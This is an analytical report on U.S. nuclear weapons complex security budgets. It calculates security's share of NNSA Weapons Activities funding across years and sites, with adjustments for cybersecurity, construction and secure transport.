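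Without the outside customers' costs and the federal staff, the FY2001 share is between 7.6 and 8.0 percent, depending on which restatement is used. The line still included cybersecurity then, so the comparable FY2026 figure is the combined share of 7.9 percent. By this measure, security takes about the same share of the weapons budget now as it did when Congress created the line.

Security's share rose by about 6 percentage points between FY2001 and FY2008, when it reached 14.3 percent, and then lost all of that gain. The long decline therefore did not start from a normal level.

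### The DOE-wide crosscuts

Other parts of DOE also have sites to protect, including its science laboratories and the former weapons sites it is cleaning up. In the early 2000s, DOE gathered their security budgets into one crosscut table. The version in the FY2003 budget, *Safeguards and Security Program Summary*, covers FY2001 to FY2003. Its main category is "field security," meaning security at the sites rather than at headquarters.

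| Field security ($ million) | FY2001 | FY2002 | FY2003 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | 411.4 | 554.9 | 510.0 |
| Defense cleanup sites | 215.9 | 221.4 | 228.3 |
| Defense sites DOE was closing | 57.2 | 54.0 | 37.2 |
| Science laboratories | 39.1 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Total | 723.6 | 877.9 | 823.5 |

The weapons sites received 57 percent of field security money in FY2001 and 63 percent in FY2002. Dividing total field security money by Weapons Activities therefore greatly overstates the share. For FY2001, the $723.6 million total gives 14.4 percent, but 43 percent of that money was for other accounts' sites. The error is easy to miss because 14.4 percent happens to be almost identical to the correct FY2008 share.

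The crosscut also covers spending just after the September 2001 attacks, a period missing from the main table. Security spending in Weapons Activities rose by $143.5 million, or 35 percent, in FY2002. The final amount was $106.0 million more than the $448.9 million DOE had requested before the attacks. Guards accounted for $59.4 million of the increase over FY2001 and cybersecurity for $57.0 million. The cybersecurity growth was at least partly planned before the attacks, since DOE's request had included $58.0 million for cybersecurity, about double the FY2001 figure reported at the time.

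Field security excludes headquarters security, which includes background investigations. These investigations cost $32.9 million for the whole department in FY2001. NNSA paid for processing clearances at its sites, but another office paid the federal agencies that investigated the applicants. Adding NNSA's portion of the investigation costs would raise the weapons share by at most 0.7 percentage points, and probably by less, because the $32.9 million also covers people in the rest of DOE. DOE put its total security spending in FY2001 at $882.8 million, after subtracting $39.3 million in charges to outside customers.

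DOE changed what the crosscut included almost every year. For the FY2003 version, it split the headquarters security office in two and moved cybersecurity and secure communications to the chief information officer. The crosscut still counted that work ($32.2 million in FY2001) but left out the information officer's other programs. The FY2004 version, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security*, combined security at two Idaho laboratories under the nuclear energy program. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Security*, the headquarters office also took over DOE's operations center from NNSA during FY2002.

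These moves changed the DOE-wide total but barely changed the weapons portion. The FY2004 crosscut raised FY2002 field security by $14.9 million, to $892.8 million, while the weapons portion fell by $0.4 million. The weapons portion of the FY2003 request was the same in both versions.

The amounts within a total can change even when the total does not. Between two versions of that same FY2003 request of $510.0 million, the amount for guards rose from $252.6 million to $277.3 million, or from 50 to 54 percent of the weapons security budget. DOE lowered several other elements, including cybersecurity and information security, to offset the increase. Comparisons of individual elements across budget volumes are therefore less reliable than comparisons of the totals.

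Whether DOE still publishes a crosscut of this kind is unconfirmed. The security chapter in NNSA's FY2027 budget covers only NNSA's program, so it cannot show whether an increase at a weapons site came from another part of DOE.

### When cybersecurity left the line

In the FY2004 budget, cybersecurity was one of seven elements of the security line. Today that line has six elements, and cybersecurity shares a separate line with information technology. The security totals for FY2007 and FY2008 still seem to include cybersecurity, but by FY2017 the Congressional Research Service was listing Information Technology and Cybersecurity as a separate line. The split appears to have happened between FY2008 and FY2017, but the exact year is unconfirmed.

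The older budgets do show how large cybersecurity was before the split:

| Fiscal year | Cybersecurity ($ million) | Weapons security line ($ million) | Cybersecurity as a percentage of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 31.0 | 411.4 | 7.5 |
| 2002 | 88.0 | 554.4 | 15.9 |
| 2003 request | 66.2 | 510.0 | 13.0 |
| 2004 request | 80.1 | 585.8 | 13.7 |

If cybersecurity was still 13 to 16 percent of the line in FY2008, the narrow share that year was about 12 percent. The enacted narrow share in FY2026 was 6.1 percent, so physical and personnel security probably lost about half of their share of the weapons budget.

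The FY2008 estimate depends on cybersecurity's share of the budget line staying fairly steady for four years. That share doubled between FY2001 and FY2002, so the lower estimate of about 11 percent, based on the FY2026 ratio, is still possible.

Moving cybersecurity out lowers the narrow share without saving any money. The effect increases if cybersecurity spending grows faster than other security spending, as it has since FY2001, when it was less than one-tenth of the weapons sites' security budget. It is now more than one-fifth of the combined total.

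### Construction projects

Construction raises security's share of Weapons Activities only while a project is under way. In FY2001, the security line included $18.0 million for better protection of nuclear materials at Los Alamos and $2.7 million for security improvements at Pantex. Together, these projects made up about 5 percent of the line and added 0.4 percentage points to its share. Construction funding then fell to $9.6 million in FY2002 and to $3.7 million in the FY2004 request.

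The West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12 received $54.0 million in FY2025, which was 5 percent of enacted security funding and 0.3 percent of Weapons Activities. NNSA received no funding for the project in FY2026 and plans none through FY2031.

Security funding excluding construction grew by $215.3 million in FY2026. This is a better measure of the regular cost of protection than the total, though it still includes some investment in equipment because NNSA pays to replace old security systems from its operating budget.

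The security budget line excludes some construction that improves security. According to NNSA, Y-12 currently processes highly enriched uranium in a building that does not meet modern security standards. The replacement, the Uranium Processing Facility, will cost $10.35 billion in total and is meant to improve security, safety and efficiency, but NNSA budgets for it as production modernization. Although there is no obvious way to decide what fraction of a uranium plant counts as security, excluding all of it makes the security share somewhat lower than it would be in a full accounting.

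### Savannah River in FY2026

The Savannah River Site accounts for more than half of the growth in running costs in FY2026. Its security funding appears to have risen from $9.9 million in FY2025 to $131.1 million in FY2026, though both amounts are provisional. No budget document confirms the reason for the increase, but the most likely one is that NNSA took over security costs that DOE's cleanup office had been paying.

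The FY2002 security chapter shows how this could happen. NNSA paid for security at the sites where it was the "landlord," meaning it was responsible for the site's shared services. At Savannah River, NNSA's security program covered only the tritium facilities. The cleanup office was responsible for the rest of the site and presumably paid for guarding it. A figure of $9.9 million is plausible for the tritium buildings but very low for a large nuclear site with its own guard force.

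NNSA has since become the landlord of the Savannah River Site. Before the change, the site's manager, Michael Budney, called an eventual takeover "logical," as reported in Defense Daily's *NNSA Takeover of Savannah River Would Be ‘Logical,’ Eventually, DoE Official Says*. The FY2025 request included a $173 million transfer from the cleanup budget for the takeover.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. If the $173 million had included the site's guards, security funding should have jumped in FY2025, a year earlier than it did. The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 may have left the security money in the cleanup budget for another year. Or the $173 million may have been for other site services, and security moved separately.

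The site's unfinished plutonium plant, which NNSA cites in its FY2027 security request, is another possible explanation for the $121.2 million, but an unlikely one. That amount would pay for about 400 officers at the complex-wide average of roughly $300,000 each, and a plant without plutonium probably wouldn't need that many in one year. Guard funding across the whole complex rose by nearly the same amount in FY2026, $121.3 million, which fits the arrival of an existing guard force. The match may be a coincidence, since a site's security budget also covers equipment, clearances and other work.

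If the cleanup office's security budget fell by a matching amount, most of the increase was very likely existing spending moved to a different account, and the site may be no better protected than before.

The national share can be recalculated without Savannah River. All four rows below use enacted amounts and the full Weapons Activities account as the denominator.

| Numerator | FY2025 share (%) | FY2026 share (%) |
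|---|---|---|
| Whole security line | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Whole line without Savannah River | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Running costs only | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Running costs without Savannah River | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Without the site, the whole line's share falls slightly in FY2026 instead of rising by half a percentage point. Running costs still grow faster than Weapons Activities, but by 9 percent instead of 21 percent. Also subtracting the $121.2 million from the denominator, on the assumption that it came from another account, barely changes the FY2026 result.

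The five-year recovery also looks weaker if Savannah River is held at its FY2025 amount. Enacted security funding then grew by 42 percent from FY2021 to FY2026 instead of 58 percent, and its share of the weapons budget still rose, from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Savannah River's FY2026 increase accounts for around 60 percent of the apparent rise in the share.

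## Program chapters: cybersecurity, secure transport and other protection outside the main line

Defense Nuclear Security received 6.1 percent of enacted Weapons Activities funding in FY2026, but several other lines in the same account also fund protection. Adding cybersecurity, all other computing and armed transport brings the share to 11.7 percent.

Each row of this table adds one item to the row above it. The dollar amounts come from NNSA's program chapters, and the shares are those amounts divided by Weapons Activities for the same year.

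| Items counted | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Share (%) | FY2027 request ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security alone (narrow share) | 1,245.4 | 6.1 | 1,305.8 | 4.8 |
| Plus cybersecurity (combined share) | 1,602.0 | 7.9 | 1,755.4 | 6.4 |
| Plus Secure Transportation Asset | 2,050.8 | 10.1 | 2,342.5 | 8.5 |
| Plus all other information technology | 2,382.2 | 11.7 | 2,827.9 | 10.3 |

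By the same counts, security made up 5.6, 7.3, 9.2 and 10.6 percent of enacted Weapons Activities funding in FY2025. Cybersecurity and secure transport together cost $805.4 million in FY2026, nearly two-thirds as much as Defense Nuclear Security.

### Cybersecurity and ordinary computing

NNSA divides its Information Technology and Cybersecurity line into two subtotals. In millions of dollars:

| Part of the line | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
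|---|---|---|---|
| Site Infrastructure | 149.5 | 150.3 | 203.3 |
| Enterprise Operations | 181.5 | 206.3 | 246.3 |
| Cybersecurity subtotal | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Information technology subtotal | 267.3 | 331.4 | 485.4 |
| Total | 598.4 | 688.0 | 935.0 |

Site Infrastructure pays for cybersecurity at the individual laboratories and plants. About 86 percent of its funding goes to staff, which is also the main expense in guarding, and 14 percent goes to systems. Its funding grew by only 0.5 percent in FY2026. NNSA is seeking a 35 percent increase for FY2027, partly to hire more people at the sites.

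Enterprise Operations funds work that NNSA does for the whole complex. Its largest visible piece is an operations center that watches classified and unclassified networks around the clock and responds to attacks. It also pays for penetration tests (staged attacks on NNSA's own systems), policy, training and a gradual move to "zero trust," a network design that keeps checking users and devices after they are inside.

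The information technology subtotal mostly covers ordinary computing, such as cloud services, collaboration tools and replacement of old equipment. But some of it pays for systems NNSA needs only because its work is secret, including a separate network for secret weapons data and another that connects to the military's secret network. NNSA also expects to use part of the FY2027 increase to fix vulnerabilities in highly classified systems.

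The program chapter has no estimate of how much of the $331.4 million for FY2026 is a cost of secrecy. The combined share excludes the full amount, so it is somewhat low. Including it would add 1.6 percentage points, but most of that is probably not security spending.

### The cybersecurity subtotal since 2001

Confirmed amounts for cybersecurity exist only for the early 2000s, when it was still part of the security line, and from FY2025 on, so amounts for the years between have to be estimated. The whole Information Technology and Cybersecurity line was about $366 million in FY2021, which is the upper limit for cybersecurity that year. Cybersecurity took 55 percent of the line in FY2025 and 52 percent in FY2026. At those shares, it would have received roughly $190 million to $200 million in FY2021, and possibly more, because its share has been shrinking.

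From FY2001 to FY2026, cybersecurity funding grew by a factor of 11.5, from $31.0 million to $356.6 million. The rest of the security budget slightly more than tripled, and Weapons Activities quadrupled. Cybersecurity's share of Weapons Activities therefore rose from 0.6 to 1.7 percent while the share for guards, clearances and other physical protection fell.

The measured growth depends heavily on the starting year, though. Cybersecurity funding nearly tripled in FY2002 alone, and only quadrupled from FY2002 to FY2026. DOE may also have categorized costs differently in the early 2000s, so the long comparison is useful for showing the direction of change but little else.

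In the FY2027 request, cybersecurity funding grows by 26 percent, but its share of Weapons Activities falls to 1.6 percent because that account as a whole grows faster. NNSA plans to increase cybersecurity funding by another 13 percent by FY2031, to $507.1 million, and Defense Nuclear Security funding by 8 percent over the same four years. Cybersecurity would then make up 26 percent of the two programs' combined funding, up from 22 percent in FY2026.

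### Secure Transportation Asset

The Secure Transportation Asset program has run convoys of heavily modified tractor-trailers since 1974. Armed federal agents escort them, whereas the guards at the sites work for contractors. According to NNSA, the program has never lost a cargo or had a radiological release on a shipment.

| Part of the line ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
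| Federal staff, travel and related costs | 149.2 | 144.0 |
| Mobile Guardian Transporter, a new trailer | 130.5 | 195.8 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 71.0 | 148.3 |
| Buildings, communications and control systems | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Security and safety training and technology | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Program management | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Total | 448.8 | 587.1 |

Secure transport can be counted as security because ordinary freight needs very little of what the program does. Agents train in tactics, firearms and detecting surveillance, and practice against mock attackers. The program does its own vulnerability assessments and simulates combat on computers. It also pays for clearances and medical checks on agents under the Human Reliability Program, much as Defense Nuclear Security does for workers at the sites. The new trailer will have a system to delay anyone trying to reach the cargo.

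The Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 defense bill would expand NNSA's legal authority to defend its sites against drones to include some secure transport activities, according to the Congressional Research Service. NNSA has asked for money to start using counter-drone equipment on convoys and has planned specialized vehicles for it, at a total cost of about $109 million.

Secure transport can be considered logistics, first because NNSA sets the number of agents partly by how much the weapons programs need to ship. More warhead work means more trips, even if the threat stays the same. Some of the cargo is high explosives or non-nuclear parts. The trailers must also protect the public in a crash, which would make them expensive even if there were no risk of theft. NNSA ran a crash test of the new trailer design in FY2026.

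The FY2027 increase fits the logistics view fairly well. NNSA wants $138.3 million more for the line, including $65.3 million for the new trailer and $64.0 million to replace an aging Boeing 737. NNSA's counterterrorism office also uses the program's aircraft. Without the trailer and aircraft increases, the line would grow by 3 percent, from $318.3 million to $327.3 million.

One compromise is to count only the federal staff costs and the security and safety element. Adding those to the combined share gives 8.8 percent of enacted Weapons Activities in FY2026 and 7.1 percent in the FY2027 request. This count excludes the armored trailers as transport, which seems wrong, and includes some staff who are pilots and office workers. The full line is probably the better choice for a count of all protection, since armed attack is the main reason for having a special fleet. But its yearly changes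 reflect vehicle purchases more than changes in the threat.

### Choosing a count

The choice of which items to count affects the trend in the share as well as its level. Defense Nuclear Security has the smallest percentage increase of the four items in the FY2027 request, so the narrow share shows the least favorable trend. This table compares growth in dollars with the change in share after adding the $3,885 million from the 2025 reconciliation law to FY2026 Weapons Activities. None of that money went to the four items.

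| Items counted | Growth from FY2026 enacted to FY2027 request (%) | FY2026 share with the 2025 money (%) | FY2027 requested share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security alone | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Plus cybersecurity | 9.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Plus Secure Transportation Asset | 14.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Plus all other information technology | 18.7 | 9.8 | 10.3 |

With the one-time money in the denominator, the share falls under the first two counts, stays about level with transport included, and rises with all computing included. So the claim that NNSA is letting security shrink relative to weapons work holds for guards and gates but is doubtful for protection as a whole. The rise in the last row is weak evidence that protection is growing relative to weapons work, because much of the rise comes from ordinary computing.

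The narrow share is the right measure for questions about guards, barriers and clearances at the sites. It is also the easiest to follow from year to year after FY2020.

The combined share suits questions about protecting sites and the information they hold. It matches the older budget line most closely and includes very little besides security, so 7.9 percent (FY2026 enacted) is a better single general-purpose figure than 6.1 percent.

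Including transport changes the measure to the cost of protecting weapons and nuclear material wherever they are. The count that includes all information technology is useful mainly as an upper limit for these program lines. It shouldn't be used as an estimate of security spending, because every large organization needs computers.

### Costs that all four counts miss

Some protection has no line of its own, and some comes from accounts outside Weapons Activities. The figures here are for FY2026.

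| Cost | Where the money comes from | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Enterprise Assurance | Stockpile Management, in Weapons Activities | $117.2 million enacted |
| NNSA's federal security staff | Federal Salaries and Expenses | No separate amount; $525.0 million enacted for the whole account |
| DOE headquarters security and oversight | Mainly Other Defense Activities | About $2.5 million at Livermore, including health and safety; total unconfirmed |
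| Counterintelligence | No line in Weapons Activities | Unconfirmed |
| Security features in large construction projects | Mostly Production Modernization | No separate amount |
| Staff time spent on security rules | Every program | No separate amount |

**Nuclear Enterprise Assurance** guards against subversion, such as secret tampering with a warhead part or with the tools used to design and build it. The amount in the table is the sum of the program's entries in NNSA's site tables. Calculated the same way, funding was $75.0 million in FY2025, rose 56 percent in FY2026, and would nearly level off at $121.0 million under the FY2027 request.

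There is a good case for including this program in the main counts, since its purpose is to stop hostile acts. But much of the work is engineering that makes a weapon harder to subvert, which is difficult to separate from designing the weapon well. Including it would raise the combined share from 7.9 to 8.4 percent of enacted Weapons Activities in FY2026, and from 6.4 to 6.8 percent in the FY2027 request.

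**Federal security staff** write policy and oversee the contractors who protect the sites. The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses*, the budget chapter for their account, divides the money among headquarters and eight field offices but not by type of work. Salaries and benefits averaged about $243,000 per full-time position paid from the account in FY2026. At that rate, every 100 security staff would cost about $24 million, or 0.1 percent of Weapons Activities, so even several hundred would barely change security's share.

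Spending on **DOE headquarters security** is harder to estimate. The Department of Energy's laboratory tables list $2.48 million at Livermore for environment, health, safety and security work under Other Defense Activities, compared with $100.6 million in NNSA's own security line there in the same year. The headquarters money spent at Livermore is therefore small, but the amount spent in Washington could be much larger.

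A full total would also need a rule for dividing headquarters costs between weapons sites and the rest of the Department of Energy (DOE). The second volume of DOE's FY2027 budget has a chapter of crosscuts, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them covers security.

**Counterintelligence** is the effort to detect and stop foreign spies, including those who recruit staff with valid badges. It overlaps with the clearance work in Defense Nuclear Security, but no program line in Weapons Activities is specifically for it. Without a confirmed spending figure, even a rough adjustment for it would be a guess.

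Security costs of very different sizes are hidden in **construction** budgets. NNSA lists some minor construction projects that are plainly for security but charges them to weapons programs. For example, Production Modernization is paying $9.5 million for a security fiber-optic line at a Y-12 uranium building. At Savannah River, it is paying $9.6 million to enclose a manufacturing center in a restricted area and vault-type room, up from an original estimate of $5.1 million.

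Other projects mix security with ordinary building work. Sandia is converting part of a building into a laboratory, and the design must include radio-frequency shielding and soundproofing to meet security requirements. NNSA gives a single cost of $5.3 million for the whole conversion. Individually, projects like these are too small to matter much, since $10 million is 0.05 percent of FY2026 Weapons Activities.

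Security features built into the large plants could matter more. NNSA generally breaks down construction project costs into categories such as design, equipment, construction and contingency. Those totals include the cost of a thicker wall or a better-placed entrance without listing it separately.

The shares may leave out security features that are funded as part of larger projects. Congress provided about $2,318 million in FY2026 for the uranium plant at Y-12 and the plutonium projects at Los Alamos and Savannah River. If security features made up 5 percent of that, they would cost about $116 million and add about 0.6 percentage points to any of the shares. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

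**Charges to outside customers** are a smaller omission. NNSA estimated that the sites would recover $25.7 million in information technology and cybersecurity costs from these customers in FY2026, in addition to the $51.2 million for physical security. Together, these charges equal $76.9 million, or 0.4 percent of enacted Weapons Activities, though the money comes from outside that account and some of it pays for ordinary computing.

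The cost of staff time may be larger than any of these. Scientists and technicians take security training, escort visitors, have documents reviewed for secrets, and wait for clearances or access. Their programs pay them for those hours, so the cost appears in the budget as warhead or research work. If security rules took 1 percent of the time of NNSA's roughly 60,000 contractor workers, that would equal 600 full-time jobs, equivalent to more than a quarter of the guard force.

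## Site funding tables: how the share differs among the eight sites

Security received 6.1 percent of enacted Weapons Activities funding in FY2026, but the share varied widely among sites. It was 2.6 percent at Kansas City and 20.6 percent in Nevada. Nevada received 3.6 times as much security money as Kansas City but less than half as much Weapons Activities money overall.

The Department of Energy lists funding by site at the end of its FY2027 Weapons Activities volume. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are enacted for FY2025 and FY2026 and requested for FY2027.

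| Site | Security 2025 | Security 2026 | Security 2027 | Weapons Activities 2025 | Weapons Activities 2026 | Weapons Activities 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 136.1 | 141.9 | 147.8 | 746.4 | 688.3 | 1,213.0 |
| Pantex | 174.7 | 180.2 | 180.0 | 1,111.1 | 1,168.0 | 1,346.3 |
| Y-12 | 266.1 | 219.4 | 227.6 | 2,715.1 | 2,359.1 | 2,435.2 |
| Savannah River | 9.9 | 131.1 | 153.5 | 1,314.6 | 1,801.5 | 3,050.6 |
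| Livermore | 91.7 | 100.6 | 103.0 | 2,404.9 | 2,295.5 | 2,836.4 |
| Los Alamos | 144.5 | 156.3 | 160.7 | 4,123.8 | 4,336.2 | 6,054.0 |
| Sandia | 93.2 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 3,000.8 | 2,699.2 | 3,493.2 |
| Kansas City | 37.1 | 39.8 | 52.2 | 1,339.7 | 1,535.3 | 2,116.3 |
| Washington headquarters | 121.4 | 159.0 | 162.4 | 1,236.8 | 1,793.3 | 3,307.6 |
| Albuquerque complex | 9.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 | 744.1 | 1,132.3 | 958.0 |
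| All other locations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 555.8 | 569.2 | 630.8 |
| Total | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 | 19,293.0 | 20,378.0 | 27,441.2 |

These amounts give the narrow share for each site, a calculation that the department does not publish.

| Site | FY2025 enacted (%) | FY2026 enacted (%) | FY2027 request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 18.2 | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| Pantex | 15.7 | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| Y-12 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
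| Savannah River | 0.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Livermore | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Los Alamos | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Sandia | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Kansas City | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| All eight sites | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Y-12's FY2025 share includes the $54.0 million construction project and would be 7.8 percent without it. Savannah River's jump in FY2026 probably comes from a transfer of existing costs from another DOE account. The denominators exclude all site funding from outside Weapons Activities. Los Alamos, for example, received $5,125.3 million from all DOE accounts in FY2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

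### What the sites have to guard

In dollar terms, security funding is generally higher at sites that hold nuclear material. Los Alamos, Nevada, Pantex and Y-12, where guards protect plutonium or enriched uranium, each received between $142 million and $219 million for security in FY2026. Livermore, Sandia and Kansas City each received between $40 million and $101 million, and Savannah River fell between the two groups.

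But among the four sites with the material, security funding varies little with the size of the weapons budget. Los Alamos received 6.3 times as much Weapons Activities funding as Nevada but only 1.1 times as much for security, so security's share was nearly six times as large at Nevada.

Guarding costs depend little on a site's workload because most of the money goes to posts and perimeters. A single post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 full-time officers before leave and training. At the complex-wide average of roughly $300,000 per officer, that is about $1.3 million a year, whether the building is busy or nearly idle. Fences, sensors and response teams also cost about the same regardless of workload. A site with enough plutonium to need them therefore has a large minimum security cost, and more weapons work adds little to it until the site needs a new building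 or a longer fence.

Land area is a poor predictor of that minimum. Y-12 has a larger security budget than Nevada, although its 811 acres are roughly a thousandth of Nevada's area of about 1,375 square miles. The size and number of the high-security areas, and the age of the buildings inside them, probably matter much more than total acreage.

The FY2027 request allows a rough test of the fixed-cost explanation, because program money grows at very different rates from site to site.

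| Site | Weapons Activities, FY2026 enacted to FY2027 request | Security, same period |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | +76% | +4% |
| Savannah River | +69% | +17% |
| Los Alamos | +40% | +3% |
| Kansas City | +38% | +31% |
| Sandia | +29% | +3% |
| Livermore | +24% | +2% |
| Pantex | +15% | −0.1% |
| Y-12 | +3% | +4% |

At six of the eight sites, the security budget changes by 4 percent or less, however much the weapons budget changes. The exceptions are Kansas City and Savannah River, and NNSA lists expansion at both among its reasons for requesting more security money. It also lists pit production at Los Alamos, where the security budget rises only 3 percent.

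The uniform growth is weaker evidence than it appears, because NNSA may have given most sites a standard increase for wages. In that case, the growth would reflect how NNSA prepares budgets rather than what guarding costs. The explanation also fits Kansas City poorly, since security needs there seem to grow with floor space and workforce.

Large construction budgets lower security's share of a site's total, but they don't affect security funding per employee. Based on the Congressional Research Service's staff counts for October 2024 and enacted FY2026 funding, security funding per permanent employee is about $44,000 in Nevada, $39,000 at Pantex, $32,000 at Y-12, $20,000 at Savannah River, $12,000 at both Los Alamos and Livermore, $7,000 at Sandia and $6,000 at Kansas City. The sites rank in almost the same order as they do by share of budget. Los Alamos again looks like a laboratory without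 much nuclear material, because most of its 12,800 employees don't work in the plutonium buildings.

The gap between sites narrows somewhat when computing is included. In FY2026, the Information Technology and Cybersecurity line equaled 84 percent of Defense Nuclear Security funding at Livermore, 70 percent at Kansas City and 66 percent at Sandia, but only 8 percent at Pantex and 9 percent at Y-12. Adding it raises Livermore's share from 4.4 to 8.1 percent of enacted Weapons Activities, slightly above Savannah River's 7.9 percent by the same count. Pantex's share rises only from 15.4 to 16.7 percent. Sites that mostly produce designs and data spend much more on computing relative to guards. The site table gives only the combined line, so it doesn't show how much of the computing money is spent on protection.

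### Construction money at Y-12 and in Nevada

If fixed guarding costs explain the differences among sites, a site's share should fall when it receives a large construction budget and rise again when construction ends. Y-12 and Nevada show this effect in opposite directions.

Y-12's Weapons Activities total for FY2026 included $716.5 million to build the Uranium Processing Facility. That was 30 percent of the site's money, for a plant that is not yet operating. Leaving it out raises the security share from 9.3 to 13.4 percent:

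219.4 ÷ (2,359.1 − 716.5) = 13.4 percent

In the FY2027 request, Y-12's security share stays at 9.3 percent, but excluding the uranium plant, it falls from 13.4 to 10.5 percent. Funding for the plant drops to $276.5 million, while funding for the rest of the site grows by $516 million, to $2,158.7 million.

Nevada's enacted FY2026 funding included no large construction projects. For FY2027, NNSA requested $288.8 million for three of them, mainly to expand an underground complex for plutonium experiments. It also requested more for experiments, maintenance and operations. Nevada's non-security funding would nearly double, from $546.4 million to $1,065.2 million, while security funding would grow by $5.8 million, so the security share would fall from 20.6 to 12.2 percent.

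Nevada's security share falls from 20.6 percent to 12.2 percent in FY2027. Without the three construction projects, the FY2027 share would be 16.0 percent, so construction accounts for a little under half of the fall. Most of the rest comes from higher operating funding, which pays for more activity at the site. The fall does not reflect a planned reduction in protection.

Subtracting the construction projects that the department lists individually would make the same adjustment for every site. None of the FY2026 or FY2027 security money is for such projects, so only the denominator changes.

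| Site | FY2026 enacted share without construction (%) | FY2027 requested share without construction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Savannah River | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| Pantex | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| Y-12 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| Livermore | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Los Alamos | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Sandia | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Kansas City | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The sites now fall into two groups. In FY2026, security made up at most 4.4 percent of funding at some sites and at least 13.4 percent at the others. Savannah River's share changes the most because its unfinished plutonium plant accounted for $1,078.0 million of the site's $1,801.5 million in funding.

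Los Alamos is in the lower group despite its plutonium because it also designs warheads, runs supercomputers and does basic research, all of which increase its total budget. Its security funding equals 19 percent of the $807.7 million it received to run pit production, so a stand-alone pit plant with the same security funding might have a share close to that of Pantex. The 19 percent is only an illustration, since some of the laboratory's security money protects its other work.

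The adjusted shares, which exclude construction, are more useful for comparing sites as they operate today. But a new plant is part of what the complex costs, so construction belongs in the total when calculating what portion of all weapons spending goes to security.

Both sets of FY2026 shares are still distorted because the site table leaves out the $3,885 million from the 2025 reconciliation law, some of which probably replaced regular funding. Maintenance funding at Kansas City, for example, drops from $104.6 million in FY2025 to $5.0 million in FY2026, then rises to $55.0 million in the FY2027 request. The law's money for overdue maintenance would explain this dip and a similar one at Sandia. The FY2026 shares at these two sites are therefore probably a little too high, although it is unconfirmed how the extra money was divided among the sites.

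### Money booked to headquarters and Albuquerque

The site shares leave out about one-seventh of the security budget. For FY2026, the department assigns $159.0 million of enacted security funding to Washington headquarters and $21.9 million to NNSA's Albuquerque complex, together 14.5 percent of the security budget. Their combined share was 12.1 percent in FY2025 and is 14.0 percent in the FY2027 request.

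NNSA is unlikely to need this much to guard its own offices. The FY2026 amount would pay for about 600 officers at the complex-wide average cost per officer, more than a quarter of the guard force.

Much of the security money in the headquarters rows probably pays for work at the eight sites, since the department also uses these rows for site work in other programs. In FY2026 it lists $205.0 million for a lithium plant at Y-12 under headquarters and $52.0 million for the Savannah River plutonium plant under Albuquerque. The table does not break down the security money, which may include equipment for several sites, such as counter-drone systems, and funds that NNSA had not yet divided among them.

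Without a breakdown, any assignment to sites needs an assumed rule. Two simple ones give these enacted FY2026 shares:

| Site | Share as listed (%) | Extra money divided by site security (%) | Extra money divided by site Weapons Activities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 20.6 | 24.1 | 21.7 |
| Pantex | 15.4 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| Y-12 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Savannah River | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Livermore | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
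| Los Alamos | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Sandia | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Kansas City | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The first rule raises every site's share by 17 percent of its listed value and is appropriate for spending on guards and barriers. The second adds about 1.1 percentage points to every share and is appropriate for general services such as clearances. The sites rank in the same order under both rules. If all of the money were for the four sites with special nuclear material, and were again split in proportion to their security funding, Nevada's share would reach 26.0 percent and Los Alamos's would exceed Livermore's.

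These adjusted shares are probably somewhat high, because headquarters and Albuquerque also hold 14.4 percent of total Weapons Activities funding, and some of that money belongs in the totals used to calculate the sites' shares. For instance, adding the $270.0 million for the lithium plant to Y-12's total lowers that site's listed share from 9.3 to 8.3 percent. Assigning both the security money and the other weapons money held by headquarters and Albuquerque to the eight sites would leave their average at 6.3 percent.

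The headquarters rows matter more for judging growth. Total security funding rose by $161.3 million in FY2026, which breaks down as follows:

| Part of the security line | Change, FY2025 to FY2026 enacted ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Savannah River | +121.2 |
| Headquarters and Albuquerque | +50.2 |
| Running costs at the other seven sites | +43.9 |
| Construction at Y-12 | −54.0 |
| Total | +161.3 |

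Running costs at the other seven sites grew by 4.9 percent, slightly less than Weapons Activities as a whole. The earlier figure of 9 percent excludes only Savannah River, so it still includes the headquarters money. How much protection expanded in FY2026 therefore depends a good deal on what the extra $50.2 million paid for.

### The same sites in FY2010

The Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget Request* (2010) has comparable site tables for FY2010, as well as totals for two years missing from the main series. Defense Nuclear Security's $735.2 million in FY2009 and $769.0 million in FY2010 work out to 11.5 and 12.0 percent of enacted Weapons Activities. These shares exclude cybersecurity, which the department already listed separately. Including it raises them to 13.4 and 14.0 percent, close to the 14.3 percent for FY2008. Cybersecurity was about 14 percent of combined security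 spending in both years, which supports the estimate that FY2008's share without cybersecurity was about 12 percent.

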